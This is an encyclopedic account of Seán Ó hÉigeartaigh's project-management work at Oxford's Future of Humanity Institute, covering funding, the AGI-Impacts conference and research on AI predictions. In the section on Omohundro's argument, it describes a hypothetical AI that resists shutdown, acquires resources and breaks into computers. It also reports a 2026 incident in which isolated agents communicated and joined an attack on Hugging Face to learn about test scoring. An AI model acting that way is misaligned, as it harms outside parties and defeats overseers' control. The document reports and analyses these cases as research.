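# Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, 2011 to 2015

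## The institute, his post and the Oxford Martin programme

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a geneticist by training, managed projects, grants and staff at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) from 2011 to 2015. FHI was a research institute at the University of Oxford that studied humanity's long-term prospects and, increasingly, existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. It opened in 2005 and closed in April 2024. Ó hÉigeartaigh did some research there, but most of his job was supporting other people's research. He later became the first executive director of a similar centre in Cambridge, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER).

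### FHI before he arrived

The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI with money from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who had turned to futurism and philanthropy. Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history. A small part went to FHI, enough to employ a few people for three years, as Tom Ough recounts in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*.

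The institute belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy but received its funding through what is now the Oxford Martin School, which Martin endowed and which cut across Oxford's faculties and colleges. Other institutes in the School worked on specific problems, while FHI's role was to look for long-term, overarching ones. The School also wanted its researchers to show how their findings could make a practical difference.

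Anders Sandberg, one of Bostrom's first recruits, wrote the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024). According to the report, FHI had only three salaried researchers besides its director in the early years, and they sometimes worked on less relevant topics to pay the bills. Their first major project, which the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008, dealt with the ethics of human enhancement, particularly of improving mental abilities.

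By about 2010 the group had concluded that enhancement would matter less over the coming years than global catastrophes and artificial intelligence. Bostrom had begun a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI was growing into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). FHI held its first conference explicitly about AI in January 2011 and hired Stuart Armstrong that year as a technical researcher on AI safety. Ó hÉigeartaigh started that September, while the institute was still shifting its focus.

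### Project manager, then senior manager

He came from Trinity College Dublin, where he was finishing a doctorate in genome evolution, awarded in June 2012. Ó hÉigeartaigh's *Curriculum Vitae* lists two Oxford posts. From September 2011 to April 2014 he was academic project manager of the Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology, a new research programme that Bostrom directed alongside FHI. From September 2013 to April 2015 he was senior academic manager of FHI as a whole, which he describes as a deputy director's role. From October 2014 he also held the Cambridge directorship.

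The best description of what FHI's project managers did is in *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014*, an interview by Nick Beckstead (2014), a research fellow at FHI, for a review of the institute's funding needs. According to Beckstead, the managers ran projects, publicised them, raised money, organised events and helped with the research. As academic project manager, Ó hÉigeartaigh looked after one programme. In the senior post he also ran the whole institute day to day and worked with Bostrom on its medium- and long-term strategy. One of his main goals was to take over the management and funder meetings that would normally fall to a director, so that Bostrom could concentrate on research and top-level priorities. The account is largely Ó hÉigeartaigh's own, and Beckstead warned that, as an FHI employee, he might have asked easy questions.

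### The Oxford Martin programme

The programme's stated aim was to predict the course and limits of transformative technologies over a horizon of thirty to fifty years, and to work out how society should prepare for them. The Oxford Martin School's *The Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology* lists the programme's fields as moral philosophy, artificial intelligence, decision theory, genomics, economics, nanotechnology, ecology and computational neuroscience. Researchers were to study a few technologies in detail, such as machine superintelligence (an intellect far beyond that of humans in nearly every field), and others, such as synthetic biology and surveillance, more broadly.

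The small staff had a wide remit, and the publications varied accordingly. They include papers on patent backlogs and the fortunes of American cities, a book on nanotechnology, Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and a paper Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote on the record of past AI predictions.

The sources disagree about the dates of the Oxford Martin School's grant. Sandberg puts it at £1.2 million for 2012 to 2014, with another £225,000 from a private donor. The School says that it set up the programme with its funding in 2011 and that the grant ended in 2015. Ó hÉigeartaigh told Beckstead in April 2014 that the project paying Bostrom's salary would end in August 2015. He didn't name the project, but he very probably meant this programme. If so, the School's end date is the better one, and the grant covered much more than its title suggests, because the same project paid for FHI's visitors, conferences,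 workshops and websites. The programme and the institute shared a director and an office, and Beckstead called both FHI.

### The 47 per cent

In the programme's best-known study, Carl Benedikt Frey of the Oxford Martin School and Michael Osborne, a machine-learning researcher in Oxford's engineering department, estimated how many American jobs computers could take over. Economists had mostly assumed that computers replace routine work, which a programmer can write down as rules. By 2013 computers were driving cars and winning quiz shows, and Frey recalls in the 2025 SuperDataScience podcast *AI, Automation and the Future of Work* that he and Osborne wanted to update that framework.

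Frey and Osborne (2013) argued in *The Future of Employment* that, with enough data, machines could already do almost any task outside three areas that engineers had not mastered: perceiving and handling objects in untidy surroundings, creative work, and social skill. They turned this argument into a numerical estimate in four steps.

1. Together with a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations by hand, giving a 1 if computers could do every task in the job and a 0 if not. They chose only occupations about which they felt confident.
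2. They described each of 702 occupations by nine ratings from O\*NET, the US Labor Department's database of what jobs involve. Three ratings stood for perception and handling (finger dexterity, manual dexterity, work in cramped spaces), two for creativity (originality, fine arts) and four for social skill (perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, caring for others).
3. They trained a Gaussian process classifier, a statistical method that learns a flexible curve instead of a straight line, on the 70 labelled jobs. It gives each occupation a score $f$ and converts the score into a probability, $1/(1+e^{-f})$.
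4. They applied the classifier to all 702 occupations and added up the workers in those with a probability above 0.7.

Those occupations accounted for 47 per cent of the jobs covered, or about 65 million of 138 million. Another 19 per cent were in the middle band, and 33 per cent were in occupations with a probability below 0.3. Occupations with low pay and less-educated workers tended to be at higher risk.

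As a check, Frey and Osborne trained the classifier on half of the labelled jobs and had it predict the labels of the rest, repeating this a hundred times with different halves. It scored 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That is a good result, but the labels were the researchers' own opinions, so it shows that their judgements followed a consistent pattern in the nine ratings, not that they were right.

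Sandberg calls the 47 per cent figure widely cited and misunderstood. It is not a forecast of unemployment, because Frey and Osborne did not try to estimate how many jobs would actually disappear. They left out wages, the price of equipment, regulation and public resistance, and they took the mix of jobs as it stood in 2010, with no allowance for new kinds of work. Their time frame was "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two".

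Later estimates are mostly lower. *Graph-Based Analysis of AI-Driven Labor Market Transitions* (2026), a study of Egyptian job postings, puts the figure for Egypt at 20.9 per cent. It compares this with 9 per cent across the rich countries of the OECD, from a 2016 study that scored tasks instead of whole occupations. *From Occupations to Tasks* (2025) puts about 25 per cent of occupations at substantial risk. That is a share of job titles, not workers, so it isn't comparable with the 47 per cent, although the study compares them. Much of the drop comes from scoring tasks, because few jobs consist entirely of tasks that a machine can do.

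Frey and Osborne's ranking of jobs has held up less well than their headline number. Gao and Huang (2026), in *The atomic structure of work*, used language models to break 1,961 work activities into 15,817 small steps and compared how exposed different kinds of step are under several measures. Frey and Osborne's scores place physical work with tools at the exposed end and planning and design at the safe end, but measures made for today's language models reverse this order. Across 618 occupations, jobs with a larger share of language work tended to have a lower 2013 risk (a correlation of −0.40). Frey and Osborne had expected creative and social skills to resist automation longest, but language models affected those skills first.

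*Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) compared the scores with changes in employment in 70 of the occupations from 2019 to 2024. Employment fell by an average of 3 per cent in the high-risk jobs and 6 per cent in the moderate-risk jobs, while low-risk jobs did better than both. The number of telemarketers fell by 51 per cent and of switchboard operators by 47 per cent, broadly in line with the 2013 scores. But the averages count every occupation equally, so a single one can shift them. Employment of models rose by 131 per cent, and without them the high-risk group would also be down by about 6 per cent. The 70 jobs also aren't a random sample, since they come from lists of the occupations most and least suited to AI assistance, and the period includes the pandemic. At most, the scores distinguished safer jobs from less safe ones, but did not separate high risk from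 moderate.

Ó hÉigeartaigh managed the programme that co-hosted the workshop on machines and employment, which helped Frey and Osborne label the jobs and identify the three difficult areas. They thank him for suggestions, as one of fifteen people. He helped provide the setting for the study, which was Frey and Osborne's own work. Its success led the work away from FHI and into a separate Oxford Martin programme on technology and employment.

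### Insurance, priorities and a policy brief

By his own account, Ó hÉigeartaigh led or was central to setting up three further collaborations from 2013 on. One was with CSER and another was with Amlin, a London insurer that also insured other insurance companies. His profile at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence credits him with establishing the Amlin collaboration. He chaired its steering committee, and Amlin paid £0.9 million between 2013 and 2016.

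Amlin brought the problem, which was that much of the insurance industry shares the same leading catastrophe models. Insurers use these computer models to estimate how often hurricanes and earthquakes strike and how much damage they do, and price cover accordingly. An error in one company's private model loses that company money, but if the shared model is wrong, "nearly everyone is wrong", as the Future of Humanity Institute's *Why systemic risk in catastrophe modelling is crucially important* puts it, and the companies that were supposed to spread the risk all miss it at once. The whole market in mortgage-backed securities had similarly relied on more or less the same assumptions before the financial crisis of 2007–08.

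In November 2015 a working party of 30 academics and industry practitioners published a scoring system for this danger. A company rates itself from 0 (good) to 5 (bad) on ten factors, multiplies each rating by a weight, adds up the products and divides by five, for a total between 0 and 100. The factors with the highest weight, 14 each, are the diversity of its models, the diversity of its risks and the competition in its markets. To rate the diversity of its models, the company estimates the share $x_i$ of its results that depends on each of its $n$ models and calculates the normalised entropy, $-\sum x_i \ln x_i / \ln n$. This is 1 when the results depend equally on every model and 0 when they all depend on one. Three models with shares of 0.14, 0.14 and 0.71 give 0.72, which earns a rating of 3.

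The Systemic Risk of Modelling Working Party's *Systemic Risk of Modelling in Insurance* includes a scorecard, with a worked example in which a fictional company improves from 61.6 to 57.8 within a year. Most of the improvement comes from new suppliers entering the market for models, but the company also concentrates its business on fewer kinds of risk, which cancels more than a third of its other gains. The scorecard's weights came from expert opinion, a computer simulation and a pilot experiment with underwriters, because there were too few recorded failures to fit them to data. Simon Beale, Amlin's chief underwriting officer, wrote in the foreword that regulators could use the scorecard. The main text advises against that because companies would learn to game it, and recommends it only for self-examination.

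Sandberg calls the collaboration useful but "not a natural fit" for FHI, which later passed the research on to Oxford's Institute for New Economic Thinking. An insurer needs to survive a bad hurricane season, whereas FHI was set up to study disasters that no insurer would survive. The researchers also had to learn the business from scratch. MS Amlin's *Computer models* says that Sandberg, a neuroscientist, had known nothing about insurance until shortly before. Ó hÉigeartaigh had left Oxford by the time the scorecard appeared and is not listed as a contributor. His achievement was to get the partnership started, apparently the first between Oxford's philosophers and an industry.

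The Global Priorities Project was closer to FHI's own interests. FHI ran it jointly with the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes using evidence and reasoning to do the most good. The project's staff analysed how governments should set priorities and handle unprecedented technological risks. Its best-known work is a report on diplomacy and existential risk that grew out of a workshop with Finland's foreign ministry. The report dates from 2017, two years after Ó hÉigeartaigh left, and he was not an author.

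Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote the 2014 policy brief "Unprecedented Technological Risks" with Beckstead, Bostrom, Niel Bowerman, Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord. Ó hÉigeartaigh said the UK government had requested it. The public version is redacted. In his notes of their conversation, Beckstead recorded that the brief was well received and shared within government. However, both men had helped to write it, and Beckstead recorded no decision that it changed.

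## Organising the AGI-Impacts conference of December 2012

FHI hosted two conferences at St Anne's College, Oxford, in December 2012. AGI-12 was the fifth annual meeting of researchers who wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that humans can. AGI-Impacts, which FHI ran through the Oxford Martin programme, covered the risks and effects of AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh was in charge of the practical organisation and co-wrote one of the papers that came out of the conference.

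### Two conferences in one place

Most AI researchers at the time worked on specialised systems. The few who thought general intelligence was within reach had their own conference series, and holding AGI-Impacts alongside it presented the arguments about risk to the people who were trying to build AGI. According to PhilEvents' *5th Conference on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI-12)*, AGI-12 ran from 8 to 11 December and everyone registered for it could attend AGI-Impacts free. On the last two days, AGI-12 held tutorials and sessions on neuroscience and on a roadmap to AGI in the mornings, and AGI-Impacts ran in the afternoons. Bostrom also gave a keynote at AGI-12 on how to control a superintelligence.

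The AGI researchers themselves proposed connecting AGI-Impacts with their own conference, AGI-12. Vincent Müller, a philosopher at FHI who edited the conference papers, thanked them for this in his editorial, *Risks of general artificial intelligence* (Müller, 2014). Goertzel (2012), who opened AGI-12, advertised the two conferences together on the AGI mailing list.

Müller's editorial is also the main evidence for who did what. Müller writes that he and Bostrom led the academic side, with support from Stuart Armstrong, Toby Ord and Anders Sandberg. Ó hÉigeartaigh led the organisational side, with help from Alexandre Erler, Daniel Dewey, Armstrong and others. PhilEvents' public listing, *Impacts and Risks of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI IMPACTS 2012)*, names Bostrom, Müller, Armstrong and Sandberg as the organisers, but not Ó hÉigeartaigh.

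Less than three weeks before the opening, FHI still needed volunteers to register attendees, keep the talks running smoothly and deal with whatever came up, in return for free admission (Sandberg, *Volunteers for AGI12?*, 2012). Two outside organisations sponsored AGI-Impacts. The Singularity Institute, a group concerned with AI risk that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), offered $1,000 for the best paper on AGI safety.

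Müller put attendance at AGI-12 at about 150 and wrote that the vast majority also came to AGI-Impacts. In a survey they later published, he and Bostrom counted only 111 participants across both conferences, and neither source explains the difference. Seven of the 111 came for AGI-Impacts alone, so AGI-Impacts drew nearly all of its audience from AGI-12.

The organisers received 39 submissions and accepted 11 after double-blind review. The Oxford Martin School said on its *Artificial General Intelligence* event page that a special journal issue would appear in 2013. It came out in 2014 in the *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*, with nine papers, one based on a keynote. Müller dropped "impacts" from the title because most submissions were about risks.

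AGI-Impacts succeeded the Winter Intelligence Conference of January 2011, where Demis Hassabis of the newly founded DeepMind spoke and Bostrom's draft of *Superintelligence* circulated among attendees. FHI expected to hold a conference every two years, according to a reply quoted in *2012 Winter Intelligence Conference videos available* (2013), but was too busy with new projects to plan another for the following winter. In September 2013 it hosted a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, with the computer scientist Stuart Russell as keynote speaker and the philosopher Daniel Dennett among the participants. Sandberg credits Müller with much of the success of the AI conferences.

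### Could anyone do rigorous work on this?

Bruce Schneier, a computer-security expert, gave one of the two keynotes. He argued that security has to become a wider discipline that depends on building and keeping trust, and that many parties, including states, undermine this trust.

Steve Omohundro, a machine-learning researcher, gave the other. His example was a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. If someone switches it off, it can't win, so it has a reason to protect itself. More computing power or a better design would improve its play, so it also has a reason to acquire resources and improve its own design. Nobody needs to program these drives, because they follow from the goal. In the published version he wrote that the chess goal would motivate "breaking into computers and robbing banks".

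His remedy, summarised in *Oxford keynote on Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (Omohundro, 2012), was to keep early systems in tightly restricted environments, prove mathematically that they are safe, and use them to design less restricted successors. He conceded that such proofs are only as reliable as the hardware and software models they use.

The other contributors disagreed about whether a machine could be good. Miles Brundage found that proposals to give AI a "machine ethics" had serious limitations that came from the nature of ethics itself. András Kornai was much more hopeful. He adapted an argument by the philosopher Alan Gewirth to show that any sufficiently rational and autonomous agent must come to understand what is moral. To be safe, the agent would also have to act on that understanding. Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build AGI, described a design that he thought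 might keep its original benevolent goals while making itself more intelligent.

Müller himself doubted whether rigorous work on the subject was possible yet. Most of the proposals assumed that a superintelligence would be an agent with goals, rather like a human, but it might have no goals. AI was too undeveloped to narrow down the possibilities, and he worried that the field's work would look like "theological speculation", though he still thought cautious progress was better than nothing. His worry was fair in 2014, but it has less force now that researchers can study the behaviour of real AI agents, even though these are not superintelligent.

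### Testing famous predictions

Ó hÉigeartaigh's own paper dealt with a problem that the whole conference faced, which was how far to trust anyone's claims about future AI. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, treated every falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction and sorted predictions into four types:

- timelines, such as "a machine will pass the Turing test by 2000"
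- scenarios, which state what will follow if something else happens
- plans, which state that a particular method will achieve a particular goal
- general claims about AI or the field, including claims that AI is impossible

They also asked whether the predictor had based the claim on a causal model, a trend with no known cause, comparison with similar cases (the "outside view"), philosophical argument, or simply the judgement of an expert or non-expert.

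Next they restated each prediction so that evidence could count against it, and looked for hidden assumptions. For trend-based models they proposed a new check, which was to ask whether the model would still hold if history had gone slightly differently. Moore's law, the exponential growth in computing power, does well on this check, because it is hard to think of a recent history in which technological civilisation survived but computing did not improve exponentially. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's "Law of Accelerating Returns", which covers both biological evolution and technology, does badly, because a few meteor impacts or a worse Black Death could have shifted its dates considerably.

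They also distinguished "grind", progress that comes reliably from enough work, from "insight", which needs a new idea and is hard to predict. Their example of insight was solving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and they asked how anyone could predict when that would happen.

#### Four of the five cases

The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name, suggested that ten men could make a significant advance in a summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. Armstrong and colleagues judged it wildly wrong but very reasonable for its time, because its writers were the best experts available, they had broken the problem into parts, and computers were already doing work that had required skilled people. Their verdict on its accuracy is a little harsh, since the proposal promised an advance on "one or more"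 of the problems, not a solution to all of them.

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in AI, attacked the field in 1965. He was right that the field's optimism would fade and that ambiguous language would give computers great trouble, but he went too far in suggesting that digital computers were near their limit. A sensible reader in 1965 would have wrongly trusted the Dartmouth group over Dreyfus.

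John Searle's Chinese room is a thought experiment from 1980 about a man who follows written rules to answer questions in Chinese without understanding the language. Searle meant it to show that a program could behave just like a human and still understand nothing, so it implies no prediction about what AI can do. Armstrong and colleagues still derived predictions from the intuitions behind it. One, which they counted as correct, was that programs built on hand-written symbols would fail because their designers mistook labels for understanding.

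Armstrong and colleagues checked Kurzweil's track record by dividing his 1999 predictions for 2009 into 172 statements. Nine volunteers worked through the statements in random order and made 531 assessments. They rated 42 per cent true or weakly true and 46 per cent false or weakly false, and could not classify the rest. Armstrong and colleagues found this impressive because many of the predictions were specific. In his own reviews, Kurzweil had counted 102 out of 108 predictions correct, and 127 out of 147. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that his model of exponential trends deserved more trust than his judgement.

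#### Omohundro's argument, step by step

The fifth case was the argument that Omohundro brought to the conference, in an earlier version from 2008.

1. **Classify it.** It is a general claim about AI, resting on philosophical argument and on the judgement of an expert in mathematics and machine learning. It also takes an outside view, because it puts all goal-maximising agents in one class and expects them to behave alike.
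2. **Split it.** The weak claim is that an AI of ordinary design *could* develop these drives. The strong claim is that it very probably *would*.
3. **Test the weak claim.** At each step, from improving itself to gaining resources, the chess machine gets better at chess. All of this is consistent with its programming, so the weak claim holds.
4. **Look for counterexamples to the strong claim.** Humans are intelligent agents, but many of them do not seek power or try to become more rational. The strong claim therefore assumes either that AIs will have different motives from these people, or that the same people would develop the drives if they became superintelligent.
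5. **Examine the mathematics.** Omohundro expected AIs to turn themselves into maximisers of expected utility, agents that choose the action with the highest $\sum_i p_i u_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability of each outcome and $u_i$ its value to the agent. A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern implies that other agents can exploit anyone who does not choose in this way. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea will pay a penny for each swap and end up with the drink they started with. But an AI might rarely meet anyone who exploits it, and it might fear losing some of its values in the change. The strong claim assumes that the benefits outweigh such costs.
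6. **Ask whether the drives would be dangerous.** That depends on their strength. An agent with a simple goal might sacrifice everything else to it, but one with more complicated values might not.

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that the weak claim was almost certainly true and that the strong claim needed further argument. They still thought the theory was useful as a simplified model, like supply and demand in economics, because designers could then explain why their own AI would behave differently. They were less careful with a closely related claim, that AI will be dangerous unless its programmers do exceptionally well. They counted it in that claim's favour that its proponents had found flaws in every quick rebuttal, but this relies on the proponents' own judgement of the rebuttals.

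There is now some evidence from real systems. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another communicated during a cybersecurity test, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to learn about the test's scoring. Like Omohundro's chess robot, they broke into other people's computers as a means to a narrow end, though they sought information more than money or computing power. This supports the weak claim, but one incident can't show how often such behaviour would arise across different designs, which the strong claim is about.

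### What the paper got wrong about experts

Armstrong and colleagues' main conclusion from the five cases was that every predictor had been overconfident and that explicit models did better than expert intuition. Five predictions chosen for their fame can't show how often experts are wrong, but the team had other grounds for distrusting experts on AGI. Psychologists have found that experts judge well when a task repeats, breaks into parts and gives quick feedback, and people who predict when AGI will arrive get almost no feedback.

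Armstrong and Sotala had also analysed a collection of past predictions in a 2012 paper, and the 2014 paper repeats the results. Of 257 predictions, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. The dates did not converge, and their standard deviation was 26 years even without those after 2100. More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. In his talk *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong, 2012), Armstrong gave his own 80 per cent range as roughly 5 to 100 years.

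Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, discovered that a spreadsheet error had produced another of Armstrong and Sotala's results, that experts and non-experts made much the same predictions. The data had no column for whether the predictor was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether the prediction rested on expert authority instead of, say, a model. As a result, Kurzweil and several others appeared in both groups.

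Armstrong sorted the predictions again by profession and found that 54 per cent of those by AGI researchers fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 per cent of those by other AI researchers. Only 8 per cent of the AGI researchers' predictions were more than 75 years ahead, compared with 23 per cent for the other group. The numbers are small, but they undermine the claim that expertise made no difference.

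Sotala accepted the correction in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) and pointed out that Grace could find the mistake only because he and Armstrong had published their data. The paper Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote also contains the error, though he was not an author of the 2012 paper. The lack of convergence and the reasons for distrusting expert judgement don't depend on the error.

### Polling the participants

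About ten days after the conferences, Müller and Bostrom sent the participants a questionnaire. They also polled three other groups: participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy of AI, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited living AI authors they could reach. They asked when there would be "high-level machine intelligence", defined as a machine able to do most people's jobs at least as well as an ordinary person (Müller and Bostrom 2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*).

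| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance | Median year for a 90% chance | Mean probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-12 and AGI-Impacts | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 | 2065 | 24% |
| Philosophy of AI, 2011 | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 | 2080 | 18% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2050 | 2093 | 6% |
| Most cited authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 | 2070 | 8% |
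| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2040 | 2075 | 18% |

The last column applies only if such machines exist at some point. The median years leave out anyone who answered "never", as 28 people did for the 90 per cent question, so they are somewhat too early.

The Oxford participants supplied 42 per cent of the replies and pulled the overall result towards earlier dates. They had chosen to attend a conference on building AGI, and they knew the people asking. They also gave the highest probability of catastrophe. Nobody polled them beforehand, so there is no way to tell whether the conference persuaded them or they already believed it.

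Müller and Bostrom worried that sceptics would not reply, and Dreyfus did refuse, calling the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. They pressed 28 people who had not responded but got only three more answers, too few to show whether sceptics were less likely to reply. They presented the survey as a measure of opinion, not a reliable forecast.

A more recent panel gave similar dates for a different milestone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of their non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If this happens, the median year was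 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records.

The panel's standard is higher than Müller and Bostrom's in most respects. Theirs required only typical performance in most professions, but it did not exclude physical work. Because the standards differ, the similar dates don't show that expectations have stayed the same. The dates are 24 and 21 years after the survey, within the 15-to-25-year range that Armstrong and colleagues found to be common in earlier predictions.

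## Funding, staffing and administering the institute

While FHI was hosting conferences, Bostrom was writing *Superintelligence*, the book that made the institute famous. It took him about five years, and FHI was short of money for much of that time. Ó hÉigeartaigh had to keep the researchers paid and spare them, especially Bostrom, as much administration as he could.

### The book

Sandberg writes that Bostrom's chapter on AI grew into a separate book because the risks from self-improving AI turned out to be much deeper and wider than expected. FHI's AGI study group discussed the work in progress, and these discussions led to further papers. Daniel Dewey joined Armstrong as a technical AI safety researcher in 2012.

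The book warned that building a superintelligence would probably be humanity's final act, whether the outcome was good or bad. *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025) retells its fable about sparrows who want an owl to help them build nests. In the story, which Bostrom left unfinished, the sparrows set out to find an owl egg, ignoring one sparrow's warning that they should first learn to tame an owl.

*Superintelligence* became a bestseller. Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it publicly, and Sam Altman, who had just taken charge of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, called it the best thing he had seen on AI risk. Some AI researchers doubted that AI safety involved any real science, and FHI's staff responded by publishing regularly at AI conferences.

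In 2015 FHI researchers received $1.8 million from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, after Ó hÉigeartaigh had left.

### Taking meetings off Bostrom

Universities expect the director of a research centre to manage it, raise money and make contacts, as well as plan its research. In *Donating to MIRI vs FHI vs CEA vs CFAR*, a December 2013 discussion on the online forum LessWrong, Ó hÉigeartaigh explained why he wanted to take over so much of the director's job. Academic grants usually covered researchers' salaries, perhaps a workshop, and minimal administration. FHI needed more administration than that because it did much more public outreach, policy work and hosting of visitors than most philosophy institutes.

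For a long time, Ó hÉigeartaigh did most of the institute's fundraising, staffing and administration himself. He listed his work from the year before: managing staff, raising funds, writing grant applications, handling the media, doing general administration, organising conferences, planning research and doing some himself. He was also working overtime to cover for a missing administrator, according to *Room for more funding at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a 2012 LessWrong post. In the comments, someone from the Singularity Institute argued that the best use of a donation might be to free ten hours of Bostrom's or Armstrong's time from grant-writing.

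By late 2013, money from the insurer Amlin had paid for a second project manager and an office administrator who also worked as Bostrom's assistant. Bostrom was still losing a lot of time to administration, so Ó hÉigeartaigh had only partly achieved his aim. FHI had also employed a research assistant for *Superintelligence*, an arrangement he thought had worked well, but it could no longer afford a full-time one. Nobody seems to have recorded how many hours these hires saved Bostrom, or whether the book came out sooner as a result.

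### A budget of £700,000

Beckstead's interview notes of April 2014, with figures from Ó hÉigeartaigh, give the clearest picture of FHI's finances. Beckstead worked at FHI, and his list of questions suggests he may once have missed out on a job there for lack of funding.

FHI had spent about £700,000 in the past year. This paid for 12 staff (nine researchers, two project managers and an administrator) and supported four research associates, several regular collaborators, conferences and visitors. A year of a researcher's time cost about £55,000 for salary, national insurance, pension, office rent and bare essentials, including an £8,000 charge from the university. With travel, workshops and a share of administrators' and supervisors' time, it came to £77,000. Nine researchers at that rate would cost £693,000, almost all of the year's spending. The comparison is rough because Bostrom's professorial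 salary cost much more than the standard figure.

More than 80 per cent of the money came from two large projects, almost certainly the Oxford Martin programme, funded until August 2015, and the Amlin collaboration, funded until April 2016. If the Oxford Martin grant of £1.2 million covered four years and Amlin's £0.9 million covered three, each brought in about £300,000 a year, and together they made up 86 per cent of £700,000. FHI had no guaranteed grant income after April 2016.

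The rest of the funding came from donors. Alexander Tamas, a private donor, paid for Dewey's fellowship, which left Dewey almost entirely free to work on what he thought most important. The other researchers, except Bostrom, also had to satisfy their funders.

Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted this trade-off. On LessWrong he conceded that FHI had failed to get a follow-on grant and was relying heavily on the insurance project to keep key researchers and core staff. But he also wanted the project because Amlin's money wasn't available to other groups working on existential risk, it paid for more such research overall even though some staff time went to insurance, and respectable work on a mainstream subject would lend credibility to FHI's more speculative work. The claim about credibility is hard to test. The argument about money is stronger, because Amlin's funding took nothing from other charities.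 He told donors that he would rather take money from companies that otherwise sponsored rugby teams, and that he would be very reluctant to see too much diverted to FHI from organisations with fewer options.

### Gaps between grants

A researcher's grant often ended before the next one began. FHI then had to pay the salary from its reserve of unrestricted funding or risk losing the researcher. In 2012 it paid both Armstrong and Sandberg this way, which used up the reserve.

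By April 2014 the reserve was back to about £100,000, enough to keep two researchers for eleven months at the bare rate. Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted another £50,000 or so, because several more researchers' funding would run out that year. A reserve could also help win grants, because FHI could promise to pay for a conference or visitors itself, which he believed reviewers liked.

Beckstead asked what FHI would do with different sums. About £60,000 would have employed one researcher for 13 months at the bare rate, but Ó hÉigeartaigh proposed other uses:

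- adding to the reserve
- prizes for students who wrote dissertation abstracts on FHI's subjects, a summer school, or free copies of important books
- flying in journalists, as FHI had done with Ross Andersen, who then wrote about its work in *The Atlantic*

Grants rarely paid for such things, whereas they did pay for researchers, so it made sense to use unrestricted money in this way.

With about £600,000, enough for nearly eight researcher-years at the full rate, Ó hÉigeartaigh would have hired support staff first: a project manager, an administrative assistant, a research assistant, or some combination. He thought more support staff would substantially increase everyone's output, including Bostrom's. He also wanted to replace the grant that paid Bostrom's salary, free researchers from restrictive funders, extend contracts and hire people in new areas such as synthetic biology.

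As a manager, Ó hÉigeartaigh was likely to think the institute needed more managers, and he offered no figures to show that support staff would have added more than researchers. FHI was short of money for both. In late 2012 it advertised a research post and found four applicants it wanted, but could afford only one. Shortly before the interview, it had two very good candidates for project manager and hired one.

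### Did he triple the staff?

In his CV, Ó hÉigeartaigh says that he expanded FHI "from 5 to 16 full-time staff" and more than doubled its annual budget between 2011 and 2015. The surviving counts support some of this.

| Date | People at FHI | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 4 or 5 staff | *Donating to MIRI vs FHI vs CEA vs CFAR* |
| 2012 | 7 full-time researchers | *Room for more funding at the Future of Humanity Institute* |
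| December 2013 | 13 staff and 3 active collaborators | *Donating to MIRI vs FHI vs CEA vs CFAR* |
| April 2014 | 12 staff, 4 research associates and several regular collaborators | Beckstead |
| By April 2015 | 16 full-time staff | Ó hÉigeartaigh |

All of these numbers originally came from Ó hÉigeartaigh. The December 2013 figures add up to 16 only if the collaborators are counted, and the April 2014 figures only if the associates are. Beckstead's notes also give a figure of 16 for "researchers, research associates and regular collaborators", which excludes the managers and includes people FHI didn't employ.

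The CV may still be right, because it covers another year. FHI had just won a Leverhulme Trust grant that would pay for a new researcher, and Ó hÉigeartaigh says he handed his duties to a director of research and a director of operations. Four extra staff by April 2015 is plausible, but no other source confirms it. There is better evidence that the staff grew from four or five to 12 or 13 in his first two and a half years.

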